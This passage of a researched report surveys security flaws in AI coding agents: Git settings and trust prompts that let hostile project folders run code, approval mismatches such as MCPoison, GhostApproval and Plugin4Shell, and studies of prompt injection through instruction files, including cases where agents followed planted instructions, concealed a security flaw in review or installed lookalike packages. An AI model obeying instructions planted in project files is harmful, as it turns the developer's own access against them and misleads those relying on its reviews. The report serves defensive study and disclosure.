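|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line agent and in later desktop versions |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Fixed |
| Claude Code, file-monitor flaw | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second flaw | Present in 2.1.252 on 1 September; still unresolved later that month |
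| Hermes Agent | Fixed in the source code on 2 September, after version 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Unpatched in 0.22.3 on 1 September |
| Grok Build | Unpatched in 1.0.13 on 1 September |

The later report on Claude Code's second flaw comes from Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026), a guide for web agencies. HOL's *CVE-2026-71963*, the source for the Hermes Agent news, warned that the developers had not yet released a numbered version with the fix, so anyone who had installed the newest release at that point was still vulnerable.

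The companies' responses varied. goose's developers acknowledged the report, fixed the flaw and explained in an advisory that `goose review` ran the project's code before goose contacted the model. Hermes Agent's developers did not assess the report after six attempts to reach them through five channels, paddo says, and then merged a fix the day after Manifold went public. xAI, which makes Grok Build, closed the report it received as a duplicate of an earlier one it had labelled "informative", a term companies use when they don't consider the reported issue a security problem.

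The Hermes fix gives an idea of how much work this takes. HOL lists seven parts of the program that called Git automatically, including the one that takes a snapshot of the project for the model and the one that sets up worktrees. The developers tested ten ways those calls could start a program, and the fix blocked them all. HOL says that the code in vulnerable versions ran before the first request, but VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* says that the user had to send a message first.

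### The three Codex flaws

OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day as GitSpawn and credited three unrelated groups of researchers. In each case, the project's program ran outside the sandbox, without the user's approval and with the user's full privileges. Each flaw involves a different Git setting.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) describes the familiar file-monitor flaw in both the command-line agent and the desktop app, which collected information about the repository without turning off the file-monitor setting. Version 0.131.0 of the command-line agent fixed it, as did desktop versions 26.519.22136 for macOS and 26.519.21041 for Windows.

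CVE-2026-19590 affected the desktop app, whose automatic Git operations obeyed `core.hooksPath`. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19590*, a project could use that setting to point Git to a folder of malicious hooks, and Codex could trigger one while processing the repository.

CVE-2026-19593, also in the desktop app, combined a filter with `attr.tree`, a setting that affects where Git looks for file attributes. Unlike a clone, a copied folder can include a filter's command as well as its name. When the user opened the folder, Codex checked the state of the files, which ran the filter without a trust prompt or any contact with the model. Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs found this flaw for Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, and OpenAI received the report on 2 June, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). OpenAI has since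 fixed both desktop flaws.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for the filter flaw, compared with 7.3 for each of the other two. These scores probably overstate the difference, because all three flaws require the victim to open a folder the attacker has prepared and give the attacker the same access.

### Why the folder has to arrive as files

Like the VS Code flaw of 2021, the GitSpawn and Codex flaws can't be exploited through an ordinary clone, because cloning doesn't copy the hostile settings. Later fetches and pulls don't copy them either. The victim has to receive a copy of the project folder with `.git` intact, for example in a zip archive, on a USB stick or through a shared drive.

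How much this limit helps depends on how developers receive projects. Digital Matters notes that web agencies often take over old sites from clients who have only a folder to give them. For these flaws, a client's folder is riskier than a stranger's repository, though a developer might reasonably assume the opposite. If a contractor handed over the weather app as a zip file, the malicious command could be in the Git settings inside it, with the app's code unchanged. A review of every file that Git tracks would miss the command, because Git doesn't track its own settings.

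Some of the published advice for people who can't update doesn't work. OpenCVE's page on the file-monitor flaw includes a suggestion, labeled as AI-generated, to clear the setting in the user's global Git configuration. But a repository's own settings override the global ones, as Digital Matters notes. grith tested the option that Git added in 2022 to ignore embedded bare repositories, and the hostile program still ran. OpenAI advises against opening copied folders that may contain an attacker's Git settings until Codex is up to date. HOL suggests cloning the project again from a trusted source.

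There is little sign that attackers have used these flaws. OpenCVE reports that the Codex file-monitor flaw isn't on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, and HOL found no public evidence of attacks through the Hermes flaw. This is mildly reassuring, but such an attack could be hard to notice because the program runs in the background during a normal startup.

### Cursor's default

Cursor is based on VS Code and has the same Workspace Trust feature, but leaves it off by default. VS Code doesn't run a project's automatic tasks until the user trusts the folder. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (September 2025) showed that Cursor ran them as soon as the folder was opened, without a prompt. An ordinary clone includes the tasks file, so the attack was easier to deliver than GitSpawn.

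Oasis called this a vulnerability, but Cursor treated it as a choice, replying that users could turn Workspace Trust on and that it would publish new security guidance. In October 2025, Cursor's help page *Agent Security* said that restricted mode "breaks AI and other features our users typically use Cursor for". It recommended a basic text editor for projects the user doesn't trust. A September 2026 version of the page gives the same reasoning more briefly, and Workspace Trust is still off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation.

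Cursor has a point about restricted mode. People choose the editor for its AI features, and many would probably click through a prompt to get them. VS Code's restricted mode disables agents too. But the advice to use another editor helps only people who already suspect the project, and the prompt exists largely for those who haven't thought about whether it's safe. Cursor could also have kept the AI features on and blocked only the automatic tasks, which Oasis recommends that users consider doing themselves through a separate setting.

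In July 2026, Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* reported that Cursor looked for the Git program in several places, including the opened folder. On Windows, a project could therefore include its own `git.exe`, which Cursor would run without asking. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the calculator, and published the flaw after its requests for news of a fix were unsuccessful.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said the report fell outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws. It said customers decide which repositories to bring into their environment, and that it provides controls to help them. Cursor nevertheless changed the editor, which now finds Git by a verified full path and no longer runs a copy planted in the project, according to Cursor's *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe*, a staff reply from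 August. In the same reply, staff call Workspace Trust "the broader control" for untrusted repositories, although most users who keep the default settings will never see it.

Cursor's command-line agent asks whether the developer trusts a project, but it too had a flaw that let a cloned repository run a command before the question appeared. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes the flaw, another Manifold finding, which was in the feature that gives an agent its own worktree to keep it away from the developer's files. Cursor fixed the flaw three days after Manifold reported it on 20 July 2026, then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

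## What does a developer agree to by trusting a folder?

A developer who trusts a folder usually lets the project's configuration start programs immediately, with the developer's own access to files and accounts. That trust also tends to cover later changes. Few trust prompts explain this, and Anthropic and some security researchers disagree about whether they need to. In several products, even a narrower approval, for a single server or a single edit, has let something else run.

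### What four prompts disclosed

*TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, compares the trust prompts of four command-line agents. In all four agents, a project's local MCP servers could start as soon as the user accepted the prompt. The model didn't have to do anything first, and no sandbox confined the servers.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list each one? | Default answer |
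|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No | Trust |

Because all four highlighted the answer that grants trust, pressing Enter was enough.

Adversa AI studied Claude Code most closely, in version 2.1.129, because its prompt had become less informative. Before version 2.1, the prompt included a warning that the project's MCP file could run code, and the user could trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off. The newer prompt contains the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and a statement that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but no warning about MCP servers and no option to keep them off.

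Claude Code also has a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers. But Adversa AI found that even after Anthropic's fix for CVE-2025-59536, a project's settings could still approve those servers automatically once the user had accepted the trust prompt.

### Is one question enough?

Anthropic declined the report. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic's security team regards the trust prompt as the boundary for all of a project's configuration, so a user who agrees to it accepts everything the configuration contains. Anthropic counts code that runs before the prompt as crossing that boundary and fixes such cases, but it doesn't count code that runs afterwards.

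Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but objects that users don't learn what they are agreeing to. It argues that a reasonable person takes the trust question to be about the code in the folder, whereas an MCP server can read anything the user can, including login keys and other projects.

There is a good practical case for Anthropic's position. Most developers who trust a project soon install or test it, which runs the author's code anyway, so holding back the servers might delay a hostile author by only a few minutes. Teams also rely on shared configuration, and Anthropic recommends project settings in its settings guide for the permissions, hooks and MCP servers that a team shares. Adversa AI's view that nobody has a legitimate reason to commit a server approval to a project seems too strong.

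However, this only justifies where the boundary is, not why the prompt is so vague about what trusting a folder allows. If it means letting the folder's author run programs on the computer, Anthropic could say so in one sentence of the prompt. The people who most need to know are those who open an unfamiliar project just to ask the agent what it does. They may not plan to install or test anything, so without the servers they would read a stranger's code but not run it. The old option to keep the servers off would have suited them well.

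Adversa AI also finds Claude Code's warnings inconsistent. If a project's settings request the mode that skips permission checks, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default. It shows no such warning when a project's settings approve its own servers, though Adversa AI considers this strictly more dangerous. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the program, and that extra protection for one doesn't mean the other lacks protection it needs.

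"Strictly" is an exaggeration, because without permission checks, a tricked model can run harmful commands with the user's full access for the rest of the session. But that depends on the model making a bad choice, while a project's servers start immediately, without the model's involvement. It is hard to see why starting them should carry a weaker warning than running without permission checks.

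Nobody knows how much improving the wording would help. Adversa AI compared what the prompts disclosed, but did not measure whether people who saw a list of servers refused more often. Its report describes developers who click through the prompt without reading it, and notes that a hostile server can have an ordinary name such as "formatter". Its other suggestions might help more. Claude Code could ignore server approvals that come from the project folder, ask about the servers separately with "no" as the default, and require the user to approve each new server once.

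### What has changed since

According to Anthropic's security guide from November 2026, interactive sessions show the trust prompt for a new folder, and a project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt. That is the ordinary case, but in its MCP guide Anthropic treats approvals stored in the project separately, as dependent on folder trust. The MCP prompt therefore doesn't by itself answer Adversa AI's complaint.

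Anthropic's July settings guide describes some limits on what a project's settings can do. Shared project settings can't change the rules for auto mode, in which a separate model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Project rules that let commands run without a prompt take effect only after the user trusts the folder. Adversa AI had warned that a repository could also include the file meant for a developer's personal settings. According to the guide, if the repository supplied that file, its rules for running commands without a prompt also require trust.

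Anthropic may be applying its principle more widely. In May, Adversa AI listed the setting for where Claude keeps its saved notes among those a project couldn't control. By July, according to Anthropic's guide, a project could choose the location once the user had trusted the folder. Either Adversa AI was mistaken or Anthropic had relaxed the rule.

But even Anthropic doesn't treat trust as permission for everything. A project's MCP file can name a remote server and specify what to send it, but Claude Code leaves out the user's Anthropic and cloud-provider credentials. According to Anthropic's October guide to permissions, Claude Code offers lasting approval for an individual action only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. The trust prompt that Adversa AI tested would not meet that standard.

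*Trusted Folders*, a Google help page from August 2026, describes a much fuller prompt. Gemini CLI scans the folder first and lists its custom commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and any settings that override the user's own. It also flags dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. The trusted folders feature is off by default, so users see the list only if they turn it on.

### Other programs that start after trust

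A list of hooks and servers would still be incomplete. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs tested two agents and found one way in each for a trusted project to run code before the developer's first request without declaring a hook. In Codex, the project could use the MCP servers that start when a trusted project opens. In Claude Code, the project's environment settings affected a program that the harness runs automatically at startup, which caused code from the project to run. Claude Code did not wait for a response from the model or ask the user to approve a command.

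Datadog Security Labs chose these routes partly because malicious hooks and skills had received so much attention. A careful developer might check both, find nothing, and trust the folder. The company advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

In the argument about consent, these tests support Anthropic's view that trust has to cover the whole configuration, since no one can easily separate the settings that run code from those that don't. But they also support the other side, because they make it more important to tell users that trust covers everything. A plain statement that the project may run programs would be more accurate than any list, although a list could still help someone who notices an unexpected entry.

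### Codex's separate question about hooks

In Codex, reviewing hooks is a separate decision from trusting the folder. OpenAI's *Hooks* explains that Codex stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the exact text) of each hook definition the user has reviewed, and skips any hook that doesn't match a stored hash. Hooks that come with a plugin need the same review, even after the user has installed the plugin. Since version 0.131.0, Codex has shown the full review at startup.

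Approving a hook is a much more specific decision than trusting a folder, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of any script that the hook's definition names. Suppose the weather app's hook runs a script that prints the team's unfinished work. Ana reads the script and approves the hook. If a colleague later rewrites the script, the definition stays the same, so Codex runs the new version without asking her.

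OpenAI could narrow this gap by including the named script in the fingerprint. Closing it completely would be hard, because the script may load other files or start other programs, and a fingerprint of all of them would soon cover much of the project. Codex would then prompt for a new review after almost every update, and users would probably stop reading the reviews.

### When the approval and the action don't match

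Every lasting approval has the same problem. A harness has to store some details of what the user approved, such as a folder's location, a server's name or a command's text, so that it can recognise it later. Any detail it doesn't store can change without the harness asking the user again.

According to Google, Gemini CLI asks only once whether to trust a folder, so the user doesn't get a new list when the project changes. Trusting a parent folder presumably also covers projects the user clones into it later. Claude Code avoids the most extreme case by remembering trust only until the session ends if the user starts it in their home folder.

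**MCPoison** was a flaw in how Cursor recorded the approval of MCP servers. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Cursor stored each approval under the server's name alone. Someone with write access to a project the victim already used could later give an approved name to a different command, and Cursor would run that command every time the victim opened the project. The likely attacker would therefore be a dishonest colleague or someone with a stolen account.

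Check Point researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days later. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests confirmed the fix. Cursor now prompts for approval again after any change to the server's entry, even an extra space. This check probably has the same limit as Codex's hook review.

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes problems with symbolic links in six coding assistants. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and a program that writes to the link changes the file it points to. In several of the assistants, the prompt or preview for approving a single edit showed the link's name while the edit changed a different file, which could be outside the project. An attacker could use this to add their own login key or to put a command in the user's shell startup file. Amazon Q Developer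 made the edit first and then offered to undo it.

In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified project_settings.json as a link to Claude's settings file, but the prompt shown to the user read only "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" The user had to decide whether to approve the edit without being told about the link.

Anthropic rejected this report too, arguing that the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. That argument is weaker here than in the TrustFall dispute, because this prompt named the wrong file and would have misled even a user who read it carefully. The TrustFall prompt left out details that a cautious user might have looked up. Wiz notes that Amazon, Google and Cursor all treated the problem as a vulnerability, but doesn't claim to have settled who is responsible.

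The two companies' accounts of Claude Code are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 onwards show a warning. Both accounts could be right if the first warning didn't cover the case that Wiz tested.

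According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, there is no evidence that attackers have used GhostApproval. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* advises users of Augment or Windsurf, whose makers had not announced fixes, to watch for updates.

**Plugin4Shell** undermined approvals given by someone other than the user. Plugin marketplaces often *pin* a plugin by reviewing one version and recording the commit hash that identifies it. The agent is supposed to install only that version. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security company AIR, showed that four agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Constantin (2026) explains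 in *Plugin4Shell* that, to fix this, the agent has to compare the code it received with the pin and stop if they differ.

AIR calls this a "zero-click" flaw. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so the term is fair for people who already had the plugin. The attacker still needed control of a plugin that the victim used, but this may not be very difficult, since AIR's earlier research described the takeover of the repositories behind 925 skills. AIR sells a plugin marketplace, which it says the flaw did not affect, so it benefits from concern about other marketplaces. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes, which supports the main finding.

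The table gives the latest published status for each product.

| Flaw | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136) | Cursor | Fixed in 1.3 |
| GhostApproval (CVE-2026-12958) | Amazon Q Developer | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| GhostApproval (CVE-2026-50549) | Cursor | Fixed in 3.0 |
| GhostApproval | Google Antigravity | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| GhostApproval | Claude Code | Report rejected; versions from 2.1.173 warn the user, according to Wiz |
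| GhostApproval | Augment | No fix announced by 8 July 2026 |
| GhostApproval | Windsurf | No fix announced by 8 July 2026 |
| Plugin4Shell | Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 |
| Plugin4Shell | Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 |
| Plugin4Shell | GitHub Copilot | No fix by 21 September 2026 |
| Plugin4Shell | Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it, because it is retiring the program |

When Google retires Gemini CLI, the most informative of the four trust prompts will go with it.

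### Runs with nobody to ask

Many teams also run agents automatically, for example to review each pull request (a proposed change to a project). These runs usually happen on a server that builds and tests the software. Nobody is there to answer a trust prompt, so the harness needs another rule for deciding whether to trust the folder.

Claude Code has no trust check in non-interactive runs, according to Anthropic's documentation from August 2026. In these runs, in programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit and in most cloud sessions, it loads a project's MCP servers without an approval prompt, according to Anthropic's November MCP guide. The cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts are less exposed because each runs in an isolated virtual machine with limited network access.

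A team's build server may be a much better target, since it often holds the passwords and keys for publishing the software. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub turned on a project's MCP servers automatically. A stranger's pull request could therefore include a server that started during the review, before anyone on the team had looked at the change. These workflows are also vulnerable to hostile instructions. Underhill (2026) reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* that a single untrusted GitHub issue could compromise a workflow.

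Anthropic's argument from consent doesn't work well here. The person who set up the workflow chose to run Claude Code on incoming changes before those changes existed. Nobody answered a trust prompt about the version of the project whose servers started.

Phoenix Security had a similar dispute with Anthropic over a setting that names a command for fetching login credentials. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* reports that interactive sessions require trust before running such a command from a project, but unattended runs don't. Anthropic replied that this was by design and compared the setting to Git's credential helper. Phoenix Security answered that Git's helper had led to seven CVEs since 2020, and that Git's developers had since added checks on its input. A more basic difference is that Git reads its helper setting from configuration that cloning doesn't copy, while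 Claude Code's project settings arrive with the clone, so Anthropic's comparison works only for a developer's own settings.

Other harnesses are stricter when they run unattended. With its trust feature on, Gemini CLI stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless whoever set up the run told it to skip the check. Codex has an option, with "dangerously" in its name, to run hooks that no one has reviewed in Codex. It is intended for automation that checks the hooks in some other way.

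In a *Feature Request* on Cursor's forum, a user complains that Cursor's agent couldn't use MCP servers in automated runs until someone had trusted the folder through the normal interface. Refusing by default and allowing an override still seems better, because it makes someone decide to take the risk. Claude Code instead allows by default and leaves operators to add restrictions. They can block particular servers, ignore project settings or load only the servers they specify, but they have to know that they need to. Adversa AI advises operators not to run Claude Code on pull requests from strangers. If they need unattended runs, it suggests running Claude Code only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and keeping publishing keys off the machine.

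## How do project files steer an agent through its instructions?

In the instruction route, a model acts on text it reads in a project. This works especially well for attackers when the text is in an instruction file, because harnesses present these files to the model as guidance. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, attacks through project files worked from less than a tenth of the time to almost every time, depending on the model, the harness and the task. Criminals are trying this too. In November 2026, Anton-Aanei reported in *AI Agents Targeted Through Malicious GitHub Repositories* 22 malicious links whose files were meant to make AI coding tools run a hidden program.

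### How the harness builds the context

Suppose Ana asks her agent to correct a label in the weather app. The harness doesn't send the model only her request. It joins three pieces of text: the agent maker's standing instructions, the project's instruction file with any skills, and the request itself. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write this starting input as

I₀ = P_system ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

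where P_sr stands for the skills and rules, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end.

The context then grows as the agent works. If the model asks to run the tests, the harness runs them and adds the result to the model's next input. In an example from UT Austin's teaching slides, the result is a line showing 2 tests failed and 14 passed. The model then chooses another step, and the cycle repeats until it answers the user. A build file is added to the context when the agent opens it, and an error message is added when a command fails. By the time the label is right, Ana may have written only one sentence of what the model has read.

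Coding agents send some project text to the model before it requests anything. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) intercepted the messages that eight coding agents sent to their models. All eight loaded instruction files from the project folder, seven of them without telling the user. Three automatically included whatever file the user was viewing. Three always sent a list of the project's files and folders, so even a file's name could carry an instruction. All eight also included MCP servers' descriptions of their own tools.

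### Why project text can carry the user's authority

The model receives all of this as text. The wording of a passage doesn't prove who wrote it, so the main clue to its source is how the harness introduces it. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) found that agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all load instruction files as authoritative. For example, Anthropic's GitHub workflow includes an instruction to "always read and follow" the project's `CLAUDE.md`.

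Agent makers have agents follow instruction files because a team's conventions have to reach the agent somehow, and a file the agent could ignore would be of little use. But when an agent reviews a pull request on a build server, the instruction file may come from the pull request itself, which lets a stranger guide the agent reviewing their code.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this by running real workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each attack five times. The attacker could only do what any stranger can, such as open a pull request or post a comment. Some attacks were designed to make the agent publish an access token, and others to make it overlook a security flaw in the submitted code. At least one serious attack worked against every provider.

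The study's most informative comparison placed the same hostile instruction in a pull request description and in an instruction file. Six of the nine models refused every attack in the descriptions except one that only ran up the owner's bill. But seven of the nine followed both instruction-file attacks tried on them. For those seven models, the instruction worked in the file but failed in the description in ten of fourteen paired comparisons. Since the request was the same, the difference must come largely from the standing the harness gave it.

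In one of these attacks, the submitted code contained a subtle flaw in a security check. Claude reported the flaw when the pull request had no instruction file, but omitted it when an added instruction file narrowed the scope of the review. Nothing unusual ran, so a log of the agent's commands would have looked normal.

The researchers ran each attack only five times, and they calculate that five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%, and five failures with one as high as 43.4%. Two other checks strengthen the main finding. The researchers reworded each of two attacks ten ways, and every version worked in the instruction file and failed in the description. The instruction-file attacks also worked every time on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host projects. On Hugging Face, however, one attack also worked from the description, perhaps because the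 agent there gives the description and the instruction file equal weight.

Isbarov and colleagues also compared their results from live runs with the predictions of three simulated tests of agent security. Of the 14 attack paths that worked in real workflows, the best simulation missed 10 and the other two missed all 14, mainly because the simulations don't reproduce the files and credentials on a real build server. The best simulation also predicted success for 8 of the 55 paths that failed in practice. The researchers told the affected providers about the flaws before publishing, so some results may have changed since.

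### Hostile instruction files on a developer's machine

Developers often copy instruction files from public collections instead of writing their own. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested what could happen if someone tampered with such a file. Their testing program, AIShellJack, inserted 314 hostile instructions, one at a time, into files from a popular collection. The instructions covered 70 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, such as searching for passwords and creating user accounts. The researchers then asked Cursor or GitHub Copilot to reorganise a project's code according to the file. Both tools could run any command without asking, and each test ran once.

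When Cursor chose its own model, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The other combinations, all on the same project, did better:

| Tool | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% or 73.9% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
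| Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Gemini was the safer of the two named models in Copilot but the riskier one in Cursor, so a model's resistance can't be judged separately from its harness.

These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Liu and colleagues counted commands that ran only in part as successes. When they checked a sample of 339 results by hand, 89.6% of the successful commands had run in full. If that rate holds for every setting, the top figure would fall from 84.1% to about 75%. The models they tested are also old by now.

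An instruction file can do harm without asking for any suspicious command. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which instruction files got agents to replace a well-known package with a lookalike. If the lookalike is hostile, its code runs when the developer installs it or starts the finished program. To keep the experiment safe, the researchers made ten lookalikes that only printed a message and hosted them on a private copy of the Python package registry.

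The researchers measured how often the agent's code imported the lookalike and how often that code also ran successfully. In the main test, which used the open-source agent OpenHands with five models, the averages were 79.29% and 67.68%. An automated search produced the hostile text by repeatedly rewriting it to work better. The best simple hand-written text reached only 14.99% and 11.35%, so a test that uses only simple attacks could make an agent look much safer than it is.

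The same text often worked on other agents and newer models. In OpenHands with GPT-5.5, the lookalike for pandas, a data-analysis package, got into the code 97.92% of the time, but the one for NumPy, a package for numerical work, only 38.55%. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the commercial agents, with lookalikes getting in 31% to 59% of the time, depending on the package. On tasks that involved changing an existing project, the rate fell to 18.6%. Wang and colleagues think this is because the hostile text makes up a smaller share of what the model reads. The lower rate is encouraging because much professional work is of this kind, but it comes from only 43 tasks.

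Wang and colleagues also read the records of Claude Code's work on 87 NumPy tasks. The attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of these, the model openly cited the instruction and complied, and in three it recognised the instruction as an attack but complied out of deference to the instruction file. It refused the instruction as suspicious in 16 tasks and ignored it in 11. In the remaining 33, it first used the lookalike and went back to NumPy only because the lookalike wasn't installed. These count as failed attacks, although the model showed no caution. If the package had already been installed, the attack might have succeeded in as many as 60 of the 87 tasks.

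It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models in the same harness were more likely to use the lookalike, which they attribute to those models following instruction files more closely. In the GitInject tests, however, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Google's newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, followed both. One possible reason is that a preferred package looks like an ordinary team convention, whereas a request to publish a token does not. A model trained to refuse obviously harmful requests could still accept one whose harm is less obvious.

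### Does it matter what the developer asks for?

Zhu and colleagues studied the developer's side of the problem. In their experiment, they put hostile code in a project's setup or test files, where it would send a planted secret to a test server if the agent ran it. The model had no hostile instruction to obey, but it could notice the code before running it.

The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, free to run anything. It covered 20 real projects, four tasks, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of skills or rules, and two ways of placing the code, for a total of 1,920 runs. The task made the biggest difference:

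| Task | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Running tests was the riskiest task partly because an agent told to run the tests will run whatever is in them. The agent also raised fewer alerts about test files. Among runs in which it had read the hostile file, it raised an alert 35.7% of the time when setting up the project and only 11.3% of the time when running tests. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the agent treats setup files as something to inspect and test files as something to execute. Running tests was also the riskiest task for the three other combinations they tried, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which was the most resistant overall. Asking an agent to run the tests is therefore not a safe first request in an unfamiliar project.

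The phrasing of the request had a smaller effect. Very short, vague requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29% compared with ordinary ones, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues offer two contradictory explanations. They first suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore the project more thoroughly and discover the hostile file. Elsewhere, they say that the agent does less work and so may never reach the file. The second explanation fits their data better, because agents given vague requests raised slightly fewer alerts. In one example, the agent ran two test commands instead of six. Vague requests are therefore not much of a defence, because they protect the developer by getting less of the work done.

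Liu and colleagues had found that the developer's request made little difference to whether an attack succeeded. They tested 20 hostile instructions with five versions of the request, and 15 to 19 of the instructions succeeded with each version, even when the task was only to rewrite the README. The two results are compatible because an instruction file is in the context whatever the developer asks for, while code in a test file does nothing until someone runs the tests.

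### When the project itself looks clean

A project can lead an agent to run harmful code that isn't in the project itself. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI products. Their project looked normal and had ordinary setup instructions. When the agent met an error during setup, it followed the project's directions for fixing it, as usual. This started a script that fetched material from outside the project and ran it, giving the attacker remote control of the computer with the developer's access. The agent was Claude Code, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

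Each step resembles something agents do routinely. Projects often fail to install at first, and developers value agents partly because they read the error message and fix the problem. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the payload was "three indirection steps away from anything Claude Code actually evaluated". Reviewing every file in the project or scanning it for malware would not have revealed the payload, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the project.

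A careful human could also be fooled by this, since the setup instructions would be the same. But a human might pause over an unfamiliar command, and would at least know they had run it. A single demonstration doesn't establish how often agents would be fooled, but it does show why a clean scan of a project is weak evidence of what will run once an agent starts fixing errors.

### Would approval prompts have stopped these attacks?

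The experiments on developers' tools mostly let the agent run commands without asking for approval, so their results probably overstate the danger to someone who reads and approves every command. Liu and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that many developers turn approval off to save time.

User approval did not reliably stop attacks in the agents that Lee and colleagues examined, either. They found 15 security issues and combined them into complete attacks. Without any approval from the user, these attacks could run any command in five of the eight agents and steal files from anywhere on the computer in four. One agent had approval turned off by default. Some could let the model judge whether a command was safe, which offers little protection once hostile text has influenced the model. The researchers withheld the agents' names because the makers were still dealing with the reports,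 so users can't tell from the paper whether their agent was affected or has been fixed. The study also doesn't measure how often the attacks work.

In one form of the write route, attackers can avoid the approval prompt for commands. Liu and colleagues changed their hostile instructions to have the agent put the commands in the project's source code, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests. The developer could then trigger the commands just by running the program.

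### Why the success rates can't be combined

Averaging these studies would not give a meaningful figure for how often hostile projects trick agents.

| Study | Hostile material | Agents and permissions | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Text in instruction files | Cursor and Copilot, free to run anything | The agent runs at least part of the command | 41.1% to 84.1% |
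| Wang and colleagues | Text in instruction files | Eight agents, without confirmation prompts | The code imports the lookalike package, or also runs | 79.29% and 67.68% in the main test |
| Zhu and colleagues | Code in setup and test files | Mainly Codex, free to run anything | A planted secret reaches the test server | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
| Isbarov and colleagues | Instruction files and text from strangers | Live workflows with their own limits | The attack's own goal, such as a leaked token or a missed flaw | At least one serious attack worked on each provider |
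| Lee and colleagues | Any text the agent might read | Eight agents, default settings | A complete attack without the user's approval | Commands in five agents, stolen files in four |

The percentages have different denominators. Liu and colleagues count hostile instructions, many of which ask for something as minor as listing the computer's settings. Wang and colleagues count only tasks in which the agent would otherwise have used the genuine package. Zhu and colleagues count all runs, including those in which the agent never opened the hostile file. The 45.5% for running tests and the 84.1% for hostile text in Cursor therefore don't show that agents resist hostile code better than hostile text.

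Comparisons within a study are more useful because the researchers changed only one thing. They support three fairly firm conclusions: the same model can be much safer in one harness than in another, a hostile instruction is more dangerous in an instruction file than in a pull request's description, and running tests is riskier than fixing a bug.

### What the defences stopped and what they cost

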